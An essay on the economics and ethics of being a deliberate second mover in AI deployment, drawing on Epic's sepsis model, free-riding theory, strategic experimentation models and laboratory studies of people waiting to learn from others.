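# The Ethics and Economics of Being a Deliberate Second Mover in AI Deployment

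## What second movers are and what they learn from first deployers

A deliberate second mover in AI deployment is an organisation that intends to adopt an AI system but waits so that it can learn from earlier adopters. Business writers also call it a fast follower. Early adopters find out whether the system works and how it fails, at their own or their customers' risk. Second movers can use much of that knowledge without taking the same risk.

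A hospital might have to choose between switching on a sepsis alert this year and watching another hospital use it first. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the alert is a program that computes a risk score for each patient every fifteen minutes and warns staff when the score crosses a threshold. Neither choice is clearly safer. Each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4 percent rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so waiting two years to switch on a good alert may lead to preventable deaths. A bad alert gives nurses too many false alarms and misses patients they were relying on it to catch.

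For example, hundreds of US hospitals installed a sepsis model that Epic Systems, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. Independent researchers then tested it at several health systems and found it poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Epic released a rebuilt version in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its main measure was the probability that a model ranks a patient who goes on to develop sepsis above one who does not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 depending on the health system, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. With each version set to catch 60 percent of sepsis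 cases, 7 to 14 percent of the old version's warnings were correct, compared with 13 to 26 percent of the new one's.

A hospital that switched the alert on in 2018 worked with the weaker version for about four years, while one that waited until 2023 could start with the better one. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running the original. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of waiting, because all four health systems in the study had already used the first version and had tuned the second on their own patients' records. A hospital new to the product can't count on the same results.

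### Who counts as a second mover

A first deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system into real use in a setting before others have shown how it performs there. A tool with a long record in one setting may have none in another. Duke Health, a university health system, built a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on patient data from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system. Summa came second to Duke, but it was doing something new for hospitals of its type.

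Deliberate second movers are easy to confuse with late adopters and refusers. A late adopter delays because it lacks money, staff or interest, not because it wants to learn from first deployers. A refuser does not intend to adopt at all. Before any of them adopts the system, the three look the same from outside and differ only in their intentions. *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) collects explanations from technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere, and the "still" in its headline could mean either refusal or waiting.

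Surveys can also make second movers hard to identify. Healthcare Innovation's *Navigating AI Adoption in Healthcare* includes results from a poll by Qventus, which sells AI software to hospitals and so has an interest in the result. In 2025, 52 percent of respondents said they would wait for their records supplier to offer a given AI feature. In 2026, only 22 percent did, and 40 percent were ready to deploy a proven product from another company immediately. Many of that 40 percent may still be second movers who have only stopped waiting for one particular supplier, since a proven product is one that somebody else has already used.

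The organisations discussed so far are mostly deployers. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a deployer as a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A developer, which the Act calls a provider, develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Epic is a developer, the hospitals that buy its alert are deployers, and Duke was both at once.

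Much of the older literature on second-mover advantage concerns developers and other makers of products. Kellogg Insight's *The Second-Mover Advantage* (2013) gives the example of Glaxo, whose ulcer drug Zantac came after a rival's and outsold it, and cites research in which pioneers did better than later entrants in only 15 of 50 product categories. Such a follower takes customers from the pioneer. A hospital that waits to see how well a sepsis alert works at another hospital normally takes nothing from that hospital, so market-share figures are of little use to it, and any complaint against the waiting hospital has to rest on something other than lost sales.

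### What early use produces

First deployers learn how an AI system fails, what harm it causes, and how to install and supervise it. Their use also helps the vendor improve the product. Access to each of these benefits differs for organizations that have not yet deployed the system.

Readers can learn about harms and failures with little effort once somebody has published them, but publication is slow and patchy. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and the earliest independent test that Wong and colleagues cite dates from 2021. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a later review in which researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, pooled 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model averaged 0.65 on the measure described above, and the averages for all the tools were lower than Epic had reported.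 Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, which is a fair answer but also a reason to buy late. The 22 studies covered 34 sites, while hundreds of hospitals had installed the first sepsis model alone. Most of those hospitals presumably learned something about it, but most seem not to have shared what they learned.

Second movers can also learn about less dramatic failures from the trade press. In *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, Bruce (2026) reported that hospital technology chiefs were dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic's software had made redundant, among them a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI cameras for detecting falls at Renown. Anyone who had held off could read this for at most the price of a subscription and avoid buying such tools.

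Knowledge of how to run a system is harder to transfer. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's model, the University of Michigan would have had to set the alert threshold at 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's setting would miss many cases, while one like Emory that copied Michigan's would get far too many alerts. A follower can still learn from the published work what to check. For example, the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, a gap that covered 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't improve their accuracy. The follower must still run the checks at its own site and expense, as Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to do. Journal articles seldom report who answers an alert at three in the morning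 or what that person does next.

A follower can benefit from the improved product without reading or understanding anything. It pays the vendor's price like any other customer but avoids the years when the product was worse. In Epic's case, early use plausibly led to the improvement, though this isn't certain. Wong and colleagues name several likely weaknesses of the first version, such as its use of antibiotic orders as a warning sign (a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects infection already), and they write that the second version addressed the earlier concerns about method. But Epic might have rebuilt the model anyway as techniques improved. First deployers can also get the new version, so the follower's only advantage is having skipped the old one.

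### Spillovers, public goods and free-riding

Economists call knowledge of this sort an information spillover because one party's use produces it and others can use it without paying for it. Once published, it is also a public good, like street lighting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists eight features that different writers have stressed in defining public goods, but two matter most here. A public good is nonrival, meaning that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for anybody else, and nonexcludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it except at excessive cost. A published finding that an alert misses patients has both features.

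An unpublished finding is what economists call a club good, nonrival but perfectly excludable, like a theatre performance that requires a ticket. Epic's own test results for its second version seem to have been close to a club good. Wong and colleagues wanted to compare those results with their own, and they cite a video meeting with two people at Epic as their source. Whether early use produces a public good therefore depends a good deal on whether someone publishes the findings.

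In economics, free-riding means using a shared good without contributing to it. A hospital that reads the sepsis studies, waits for the second version and contributes no results is free-riding. The term doesn't by itself imply wrongdoing. People who read restaurant reviews but never write any are also free-riding, and hardly anyone thinks they wrong the reviewers.

In its narrower moral sense, free-riding means benefiting in a way that is unfair to those who bore the burden. Showing this unfairness takes a separate argument, and that argument can't rest on harm to the first deployer. Published knowledge is nonrival, so a hospital that uses it leaves the first deployer no worse off. The usual reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, is that free-riding can be unfair even when it is harmless, because the free rider claims an exemption that it relies on others not to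 claim. Moral theory, not the economic description, has to settle whether this charge fits a hospital that waits when the first deployer went ahead for its own reasons and asked for nothing in return.

Waiting is not always free-riding, even in the economic sense, because a second mover that tests the system on its own patients and publishes the result adds to what other hospitals know. Summa Health came after Duke, but other community hospitals learned something new about Duke's model from the test on Summa's patient data.

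### Who decides and who bears the risk

The first hospital pays for the licence and its staff's time, while its patients bear the risk of a missed case or a needless treatment. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) offers a way to distinguish such parties. The analyst lists everyone a risky decision concerns and asks whether each person is exposed to the risk, benefits from it, or makes the decision. One person can hold several of these roles, and someone who takes up rock climbing holds all three. The analyst then looks for ethically troubling combinations of roles. An obvious candidate is being exposed to the risk without benefiting from it or having a say in the decision.

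When a hospital is the first to deploy a sepsis alert, its executives make the decision, while its patients are exposed to the risks and may also benefit if the alert works. Nurses take on extra work, since even with Epic's improved version staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that arises in the following twelve hours. Patients at hospitals that waited benefit most clearly from whatever the first hospital learns. But they also risked going without a tool that might have helped them, and they had no more say in their hospital's decision than patients at the first hospital did.

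European legislators noted part of this gap in *Recital 13* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They wrote that the use of a system may, depending on its type, affect people other than the deployer. A bank's system may affect its customers, for example, and a benefits agency's system may affect claimants. If a second mover owes anything for what it has learned, it may owe it to the people on whom the first deployer tried the system rather than to the first deployer.

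### Waiting as business advice

Consultants and technology companies still treat waiting as a respectable strategy. Oliver Wyman's *Not Just A Faster Horse*, a consultancy's advice to health-care leaders, lists the early adopter, the fast follower and the "deliberate slow-roller" as positions a leader might hold. Microsoft's *AI at work* presents executives with the fast follower's case, which is that waiting for the technology to mature and blueprints to emerge avoids expensive churn. It calls both that case and the case for going early reasonable, although Microsoft sells the technology.

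Boston Consulting Group (BCG) makes the fullest version of the argument for waiting. In *The Second Mover Advantage*, Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner (2026) argue that companies which bought AI early overpaid for immature technology, often at a loss, and that companies which held back until 2025 or 2026 can now do better. They calculate the net reward from AI as value realisation (how much of the technology's promise a company can obtain) multiplied by differentiation (how far its rivals lack the same thing), minus the cost of entry. Because the first two terms multiply, the reward is small when either is near zero. Value realisation was low early on because the technology did not work well enough, and differentiation will be low later because everyone will have it. In between, entry has become cheaper and faster. By BCG's figures, the price of running a capable model fell from about $30 per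 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in 2021 to $0.25 or less, and the time to build a company system fell from about eighteen months to between three and six.

Although Levin and colleagues praise the second mover, they tell companies to stop waiting now. They warn of a "third mover disadvantage" from 2027 and call followers who neither commit to AI nor invest selectively the least defensible group.

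The BCG report is weak evidence that waiting is profitable. BCG itself calls the report's curves only "directionally illustrative". The strongest statistic is that 65 percent of companies that have integrated AI thoroughly see a significant effect on operating profit, compared with 10 percent of those at an early stage. This compares companies by how thoroughly they use AI, not by when they started, and some of the thorough users may well have started first. BCG also sells the kind of project it recommends. The report does show that a prominent adviser now tells companies they can profit from having let others go first. The formula has no term for harm that first or second movers cause to customers or the public.

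Two questions remain. The first is whether deliberate following is free-riding and, if so, whether it wrongs anyone. The second is whether it makes AI deployment safer, because fewer people encounter a system before its faults are known, or leaves everyone with too little information, because too few organisations go first and find those faults.

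## Why each organisation may prefer that another goes first

Economists call it a waiting game when each party would rather another went first, though all gain if someone does. Hospitals considering the same AI tool can end up in one even if nobody acts foolishly or in bad faith. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

### Two hospitals and one tool

A hospital is considering a tool that is equally likely to be good or bad. In each period of use, a good tool gains the hospital 10 after all costs, and a bad one loses it 15. There are two periods, perhaps a year each, and the hospital values a gain in period 2 at 0.9 times the same gain in period 1. If any hospital uses the tool in period 1, all hospitals learn before period 2 whether it is good. A hospital that finds its tool is bad can switch it off at no cost. The payoffs are the hospital's own, so they exclude any harm to patients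 that doesn't affect its finances.

In period 1, the hospital's expected payoff from using the tool, e, is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5. By using the tool, the hospital also learns whether it is good. In period 2, a hospital that knows this uses the tool only if it is good, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 = 5, or 4.5 after discounting. This discounted payoff, V, is the value of knowing. A hospital with nobody to learn from gets e + V = 2.0 if it deploys and nothing if it doesn't, so it deploys, accepting an expected loss in period 1 to find out whether the tool is good.

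Suppose a second hospital is in the same position. For each pair of choices in period 1, the table lists hospital A's payoff first and hospital B's second.

| | B deploys | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A deploys** | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0, 4.5 |
| **A waits** | 4.5, 2.0 | 0, 0 |

If B deploys, A does better by waiting, because it learns from B's deployment without taking the first-year loss. If B waits, A does better by deploying. If both wait, neither knows anything new in period 2, so deploying the tool still carries an expected loss, and both end with nothing.

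The best joint outcome is one first deployer and one second mover, for a total of 6.5. This outcome is also stable, because once the roles are fixed, neither hospital gains by changing its choice. But each hospital would rather have the second mover's 4.5 than the first deployer's 2.0, and nothing in the example determines which hospital gets which role.

For parties that are alike and can't agree on roles, economists usually look at the symmetric equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by departing alone, and in a symmetric one all parties follow the same rule. Here the rule is to deploy with some probability q. Hospitals needn't toss coins for this to make sense, since q can simply describe how unsure each one is about what the other will do. Deploying yields 2.0 whatever the other hospital does, and waiting yields 4.5 × q. If one of these were larger,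 both hospitals would choose it for certain, so the two must be equal:

q = (e + V) / V = 2.0 / 4.5 = 4/9.

Each hospital therefore waits with probability 5/9, and the chance that neither starts is 5/9 × 5/9, or 0.31. The chance that both deploy is 0.20, in which case one of them has taken the first-year risk for no extra knowledge. Each hospital can expect 2.0, the same as if the other did not exist, for a total of 4.0. Sharing information could have added 2.5 to the total, but the hospitals lose all of that gain when each tries to let the other go first.

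### More hospitals

One might expect a first deployer to be easier to find among ten hospitals than among two. In the symmetric equilibrium the opposite is true. With N hospitals, one that waits learns the truth if at least one of the other N − 1 deploys, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^(N−1). For waiting and deploying to be equally good,

V × [1 − (1 − q)^(N−1)] = e + V,

and therefore (1 − q)^(N−1) = −e/V. The left-hand side is the chance that all the others hold back. To get the chance that nobody at all starts, raise 1 − q to the power N instead of N − 1:

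P(nobody starts) = (−e/V)^(N/(N−1)).

In the example, −e/V is 5/9. The next table shows how the results change as the group grows. The best total assumes only one first deployer, since a second would add a loss without adding knowledge.

| Hospitals | Chance that each deploys | Chance that nobody starts | Total payoff in equilibrium | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
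| 3 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 20.0 | 42.5 |

As the number of hospitals, N, grows, the chance that nobody starts approaches 5/9, or about 0.56. A hospital is willing to deploy only if it thinks there is at least a 5/9 chance that all the others will hold back. For that chance to stay the same in a larger group, each hospital must be less likely to deploy. The loss from nobody starting also grows, because more hospitals could have used the knowledge from a first deployment.

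The example overstates the damage because it has only two periods. With more time, hospitals that saw nobody start could reconsider, and part of the loss would be a delay. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the hospitals can't agree on who goes first. Two hospitals whose technology chiefs talk to each other might agree in an afternoon, but two hundred would find it harder.

### When waiting pays

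The problem arises only when e is negative. If the tool is worth trying for its first-year results alone, a hospital that deploys gets e + V, which is at least V, the most that waiting can yield, so no hospital has a reason to wait, however many others there are. This is why a payment to the first deployer can end a waiting game. In the example, any payment above 2.5 would be enough.

The outcome depends on p, the probability that the tool is good, with e = 25p − 15 and V = 9p. Above p = 0.60, e is positive and every hospital deploys. Between 0.44 and 0.60, a lone hospital would deploy, but each hospital in a group would rather wait for another to go first. Below 0.44, not even a lone hospital would try the tool. But a single trial would be worthwhile for two hospitals taken together down to p = 0.35, and for ten down to 0.13, because all of them would use the result. Some tools worth trying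 therefore get no trial.

These limits assume that a hospital can switch off a bad tool. Suppose instead that a hospital which deploys in period 1 must keep the tool for both periods, perhaps because of a contract or because staff have reorganised their work around it. Going first then risks a second bad year, and waiting is better than deploying until p reaches 0.74. Hospitals therefore wait for each other over a narrower range of p when they can undo adoption with little loss if harm appears.

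The example also assumes that a waiting hospital always learns how the other's deployment went, but news of results spread imperfectly in the case of Epic's sepsis model. If the waiting hospital learns the result only with probability r, waiting while the other deploys yields 4.5 × r. When r is below 4/9, deploying is better whatever the other hospital does, so neither waits and each takes the risk of testing the tool itself. The incentive to wait is therefore strongest where first deployers report their results well.

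### Learning that takes time

Hospitals seldom know for sure whether a tool works after one period. They see a mix of good and bad results over time and adjust as they go. Economists study this with a model called the two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that may turn out better or worse, which only becomes clear through use. Economists call it experimentation when a player uses the risky option while its quality is still uncertain.

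Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended this problem from one player to many who can learn from one another's results. They found the free-riding that the two-hospital example suggests. They also found an opposing "encouragement effect", in which a player may experiment more now because others are likely to experiment later.

*Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016), a survey of this research, explains both effects by asking what one player should do if all the others behaved as if they were alone. Suppose hospitals gain confidence in a tool for as long as it doesn't fail, and a lone hospital would use it whenever it thought the tool was more than 40 percent likely to be good. At 41 percent, the other hospitals are all using the tool, so one hospital can free-ride by stopping, which saves it the expected loss while it still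 sees their results. At 39 percent, nobody is using the tool, and nobody will learn anything unless one hospital moves first. If that hospital uses the tool for a while without a failure, everyone's confidence rises past 40 percent, the others join in, and it learns from all of them. This prospect leads it to accept a loss that it wouldn't accept if it were alone, which is called the encouragement effect.

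A hospital thus has less reason to use an AI tool today if another hospital is already using it, but more reason to start now if the other will use it next year. This encouragement effect depends on impatience, because the pioneer benefits by getting the others' results sooner. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, Keller and Rady (2020) studied players who do not discount the future and found that the effect vanished. The players still free-rode, both on each other and on free background information, which for a hospital would include journal articles.

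The two-hospital example has no encouragement effect either. One period of use settles the question, so the first hospital to deploy has nothing more to learn by encouraging the other to deploy too.

### A model in which the group learns no more than one member would

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) solved a simple version of this problem exactly in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Their example is health authorities deciding how many patients to give an established drug with a known cure rate and how many to give a new drug that is either much better or little better than a placebo. In the model, a bad drug never works and a good one succeeds at random times, so the first success anywhere proves to everyone that the new drug is good.

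Until that happens, the absence of success is evidence against the drug, and everyone's belief that it is good falls. The more patients receive it without success, the faster the belief falls. Eventually the belief is too low to justify going on, and all the authorities return to the old drug permanently. They may be giving up on a good drug because of bad luck.

How low the belief should fall before everyone stops depends on how many parties can use the answer. Let s be the payoff of the safe option, g the average payoff of a good risky one, λ the rate at which one user of a good option has successes, r the discount rate, and N the number of players. If the players act together to maximise their joint payoff, they should stop when the belief reaches

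p*(N) = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs], where μ = r/λ.

This cut-off falls as N rises, so a larger group should be more persistent. With s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, a player who cared only about the immediate payoff would stop at a belief of s/g, or 0.5. A lone player who also valued information would stop at 0.33, two players acting together at 0.25, and ten acting together at 0.08.

Keller and colleagues then let each player act for itself. They looked at Markov equilibria, in which each player's choice depends only on the current belief about the risky option, not on who did what in the past. Only one such equilibrium is symmetric, and in it all experimentation stops at the lone player's cut-off, however many players there are. Ten health authorities together would therefore test the new drug no more than one would alone.

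With the numbers above, if the players start with a belief of 0.5 and the drug is good, ten players who act together abandon it by mistake with probability 1/11, compared with 1/2 in the symmetric equilibrium. If the players are more patient, with μ = 0.1 instead of 1, these probabilities fall to about 1 percent and 9 percent. The equilibrium is also slow, because each player shifts more of its resources to the safe option as the belief approaches the cut-off. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that the group gets ever closer to the cut-off without reaching it.

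The players still benefit from having other players, because they share the burden of the trial. But at beliefs where they split their resources between the two options, each player's payoff doesn't depend on the number of players. The same was true in the two-hospital example, where each hospital got 2.0 no matter how many others there were.

None of the other Markov equilibria is fully efficient either, because near the point where the group ought to stop, each player gains only 1/N of what one more trial costs. The player that runs the trial pays the full cost, so it stops earlier.

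Taking turns helps somewhat. Keller and colleagues found equilibria in which one player experiments while the other free-rides, and later they swap. The more evenly the players share the burden, the faster they learn. But if they swap only a finite number of times, the total amount of experimentation is still that of a lone player. The last player to experiment knows that nobody will follow, so it stops where it would have stopped alone. With infinitely many swaps, each shorter than the one before, no player is ever last, and the group can come close to the right total, though too slowly. This last result has little practical value, because later work found that it does not carry over to players who can change course only at set intervals, as any real organisation must.

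### When the news is a failure

In the drug example the informative event is a success, but people who worry about a new AI system are often waiting for a failure. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, reversed the model to cover this case. In their version, a risky machine breaks down less often if it is good than if it is bad, so each month without a breakdown raises its users' confidence. Their example is the lithium-ion aircraft battery. Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing several fires on Boeing's 787.

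The outlook for going first is better here. If a good machine never fails and the players start out optimistic enough, the equilibrium is fully efficient, with everybody using the machine until the first breakdown and then stopping. When the players are less confident, the presence of others always leads somebody to start where a lone player would not. This encouragement effect arises because a period without breakdowns draws others in, which gives the pioneer more to learn from them. Free-riding still outweighs the effect, so less confident players experiment too little. But free-riding is less attractive than in the drug model. In the equilibria where one player experiments and another free-rides while the costs of trying are high, the free-rider does worse than the experimenter.

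Which model fits an AI tool depends on how the tool fails. A system that works well but might one day cause a serious accident resembles the battery. A poor sepsis alert resembles the ineffective drug, because nothing dramatic happens and the hoped-for improvement does not appear. The model predicts less willingness to keep trying tools of this second kind, which may well be more common in hospitals.

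*Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) describes a stronger form of encouragement. When innovators create public knowledge, they speed up discovery for one another, and the prospect of better innovations later makes exploring now more worthwhile. This feedback can greatly reduce free-riding. The effect seems more relevant to developers that build on each other's methods than to hospitals deciding whether to deploy a finished product.

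### Whether a threat to stop can cure free-riding

*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) argues that the pessimistic results come largely from the restriction to Markov equilibria, in which players respond only to the current belief about the tool and so can't respond to a partner that has stopped doing its share. If each player's choice can depend on the whole history of what the others have done, fully efficient equilibria exist in some settings.

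These equilibria work through a threat. Each player experiments as long as all the others do. If one stops, the others stop too, and they start again only after a random delay or if the outlook becomes very good. In one of the paper's numerical examples, five players acting together should continue until their belief falls to 0.27, while a lone player would give up at 0.45. Suppose the belief is 0.30 and one player considers leaving the work to the other four. If it stops, they stop too, and all learning ends because no player wants to experiment alone at 0.30. That reluctance also makes the threat credible. The player must therefore choose between a trial by everyone and a trial by no one, which is the same choice the group faces, so it continues. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium of the same example, the group gives up earlier, at 0.40.

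The result has several requirements:

- Each player must be able to see what the others do and what results they get.
- Players must be able to revise their choices at short intervals, so that punishment follows quickly.
- Good news must arrive in small steps. A large piece of good news would make everyone want to use the tool regardless of who had shirked, and the threat would lose its force.

Whether the cure works depends on the last condition. When results arrive as a continuous noisy stream, as in Bolton and Harris's model, free-riding need not prevent efficiency. When good news comes only in distinct events that are suggestive but not conclusive, the cure may be partial. In a second five-player example, experimentation stops at 0.40 in the best equilibrium, compared with 0.27 in the joint optimum and 0.45 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium. When a single success proves that the tool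 is good, as in the drug model, the players still give up exactly where a lone player would, although they can experiment at full speed until then. Hörner and colleagues conjecture that the breakdown model also has efficient equilibria.

The mathematics is unfavourable in the two-hospital example, because one period of use reveals everything and leaves nothing to withhold from a hospital that waited. Even where the mathematics is favourable, the threat is hard to picture among real hospitals. Each would have to notice within weeks that another had dropped out of a trial, then suspend its own use of a promising tool. A small consortium with shared data might manage this, but several hundred hospitals that buy from the same supplier and rarely see each other's results could not. The paper shows that shared information doesn't make free-riding unavoidable, but it doesn't show that unorganised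 groups will escape it. Laboratory tests are a better guide to which equilibrium people reach.

### When others can see the use but not the results

The models so far assume that all players see each other's results. Often, though, a hospital can see that another is using a tool but not how well it works there. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, analysed this case with two players who take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one. Each player sees the other's choices but not the other's payoffs. As in the drug model, a single success proves that the risky option is good, and a player that has had one uses it from then on.

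Continued use is therefore ambiguous, because a player may have succeeded or may still be trying. A player that has had no success can exploit this by carrying on, so that the second player thinks the tool may have been proved good and keeps trying it too. The first player then learns from those trials. The second player knows this is possible and partly discounts the first player's continued use.

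This possibility makes each trial more valuable, because one trial may prompt another. Suppose a trial costs 1, a good tool returns 4 in half of all trials, and the discount factor is 0.9. By the formulas in the paper, a lone player stops when its belief that the tool is good falls below 0.15. A player that expects one more trial of its own to prompt one by its partner continues until its belief falls below 0.12. The joint optimum is to continue until 0.09. Hiding results moves the players towards that optimum, the opposite of what one would expect from the usual case for openness.

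The main result is that players experiment at least as much when results are private as when they are public. The revised version, *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026), shows that if the tool is bad, the number of trials is at least the socially best number minus two and at most twice the socially best number. The 2025 version had put the lower limit at the socially best number. Secrecy can therefore replace too little experimentation with too much.

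These limits hold only for equilibria in which players don't randomise and conclude that a partner's trials failed if they see it return to the safe option. Such equilibria don't always exist, particularly when players are very patient. The comparison also counts only trials, not the time a player takes to learn that its partner has succeeded. Under secrecy this may be a long time, and in a larger group many players would be waiting.

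Sometimes players can see results but not who is making an effort. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that the effect of hiding effort depends on the kind of news. Where players are waiting for a success, a partner that visibly slacks leaves the others more hopeful than another failed trial would have, so they work harder. This rewards slacking, so hiding effort reduces slacking. Where players are waiting for a failure, a partner that visibly holds back deprives the others of reassurance, and they become more cautious. That caution penalises the slacker, so it helps if everyone can see who is using the tool.

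Epic's first sepsis model comes closer to the case where others can see that a product is used but not how well it works. It was widely installed, but its results were seldom reported. A hospital that looked only at the number of users could easily have thought the model was proven. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because a hospital that keeps a mediocre alert running out of habit looks the same to outsiders as one that is pleased with it.

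## Whether people and firms really hold back

In laboratory experiments and in oil drilling, people and firms do hold back when they can learn from others. Not all do so to the degree theory predicts, and some hold back even when there is nobody to wait for.

### A game with shared or separate luck

*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) tested the drug-trial model of Keller, Rady and Cripps on 100 people at a university in Sydney, in groups of two or three. Each player chose, second by second, between a safe option that paid 10 points a second and a risky one that was equally likely to be good or bad. A good risky option paid 2,500 points at random moments, about once every 100 seconds, and a bad one never paid. Games ended at a random time, after two minutes on average, and players could see each other's choices and winnings throughout.

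In half the groups, the risky option was either good for every member or bad for every member, so players could learn from each other's results. In the other half, each player's option was good or bad independently, so they could not. Eye-tracking suggests players understood the difference. When players in pairs with independent options looked at winnings, 87 percent of their glances were at their own, compared with 61 percent in pairs with a shared option.

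Before a payout settled whether the option was good, pairs with a shared option spent 59 percent of their time on it, compared with 82 percent for pairs with separate options. In groups of three, the figures were 54 and 84 percent. Part of this gap isn't free-riding, because a player who sees two people fail has good reason to give up sooner than a player who sees only one fail. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore also compared similarly pessimistic players, for whom the chance that the option was good had fallen to between about 23 and 35 percent. At those odds a lone player should carry on, but in the model's Markov equilibria at least one member of a group sits out. Players with a shared option used it about 51 percent of the time in this range, compared with 78 percent for those with separate options.

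Free-riding didn't eliminate all the benefit of shared information. In pairs, players with a shared option averaged 1,236 points, compared with 1,031 for those with separate options. In groups of three, the averages were 1,420 and 981.

The experiment also gives evidence on which equilibrium people reach. In the best one available, everybody uses the risky option until the odds fall to the point where a lone player would give up, and then everybody stops. About 80 percent of players with separate options followed a simple rule of this kind, but fewer than a third of those with a shared option did. Groups with a shared option often had what Hoelzemann and Klein call a "lonely pioneer", one player who used the risky option while the rest played safe. Before the first success, pairs with a shared option had a lonely pioneer 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for pairs with separate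 options. In groups of three, the figures were 50 and 8 percent.

Players in these pairs also switched between options about three times a game, compared with less than once when their options were separate. Hoelzemann and Klein suspect the players were trying to take turns. If so, they had found a way to share the burden without talking, though unlike hospitals, they could see each other's every move.

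The experiment found no sign of the encouragement effect that Bolton and Harris described, but the model it tested doesn't predict one.

### Holding back with nobody to wait for

Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, used a simpler game that helps separate free-riding from ordinary caution. Fifty-two students each played 20 rounds with changing partners, and each round had two periods. In each period, a player could take a fixed sum or draw three balls from an urn, earning $5 for every red one. Players did not know what share of the balls was red, but it stayed the same for both periods. Both players saw the results of any first-period draws before the second period began. A player who considers every share equally likely expects $7.50 from three draws.

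The fixed sum was $4, $8 or $12, depending on the player. In the first period, a player offered $4 should always draw and one offered $12 never should. A player offered $8 always had a partner of one of these two types, and the right choice depended on which:

- With a $12 partner, who won't draw, the $8 player should go first. Drawing costs 50 cents in expectation, but the information is worth $1.25 in the second period.
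- With a $4 partner, who will draw anyway, the $8 player should wait. Three more draws would still cost 50 cents, but they would add only about 14 cents to the value of what the partner's draws reveal.

The $4 and $12 players nearly always chose as predicted. The $8 players drew 47 percent of the time with a $12 partner and 22 percent with a $4 partner. This difference of 25 percentage points is strategic, since these players held back more when their partner was likely to draw. But with a $12 partner they had no one to free-ride on and in theory should always have drawn, yet they declined 53 percent of the time. Boyce and colleagues attribute this mainly to short-sightedness, because a player who thinks only about the current period will take the $8. The later journal version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), also reports a bias towards too little experimentation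 and a significant strategic effect.

The strategic effect is better established than the general bias. Hoelzemann and Klein point out that players weren't told the odds of facing a good urn, so a dislike of unknown odds could explain some of their caution. Mistakes were also cheap, with an expected cost of at most 75 cents for an $8 player. Neither explanation accounts for players drawing twice as often with one type of partner as with the other.

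If hospitals behave similarly, some that turn down a promising AI tool do so because they undervalue what a trial would teach them, not because they are waiting for another hospital to go first. They would turn it down even if no other hospital existed. A payment to the first deployer might still persuade them, but a promise that others will share the burden might not.

People who start can also be slow to stop. In the urn game, players who had drawn in the first period were about 20 percentage points more likely to draw in the second, after allowing for what the draws had shown. In two of the six games in Sydney, the odds fell so low that even a lone player should have given up. Players with separate options still used the risky one 66 to 76 percent of the time, and those with a shared option used it 33 to 51 percent of the time. A hospital that keeps a mediocre alert running may be making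 the same mistake.

### Teams that share the reward

Brütt (2025) reports a more hopeful result in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*. Over two stages, two players each chose how much costly effort to put into a project of unknown quality. If either succeeded, both received the same reward. Some pairs worked on one joint project and others on separate projects, and only some could see how hard their partner had worked.

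Players in Brütt's study experimented more when they could see each other's effort, and also when they worked on a joint project. Theory predicts that partners on a joint project will work less when effort is visible. Failing after hard work in the first stage makes the project look worse than failing after barely trying, so a player who wants a hopeful partner in the second stage has a reason to do less in the first. The players did grow more pessimistic after failures, so they had understood the information. Brütt's explanation is that joint, visible work encouraged people to lead by example and created a norm of high effort.

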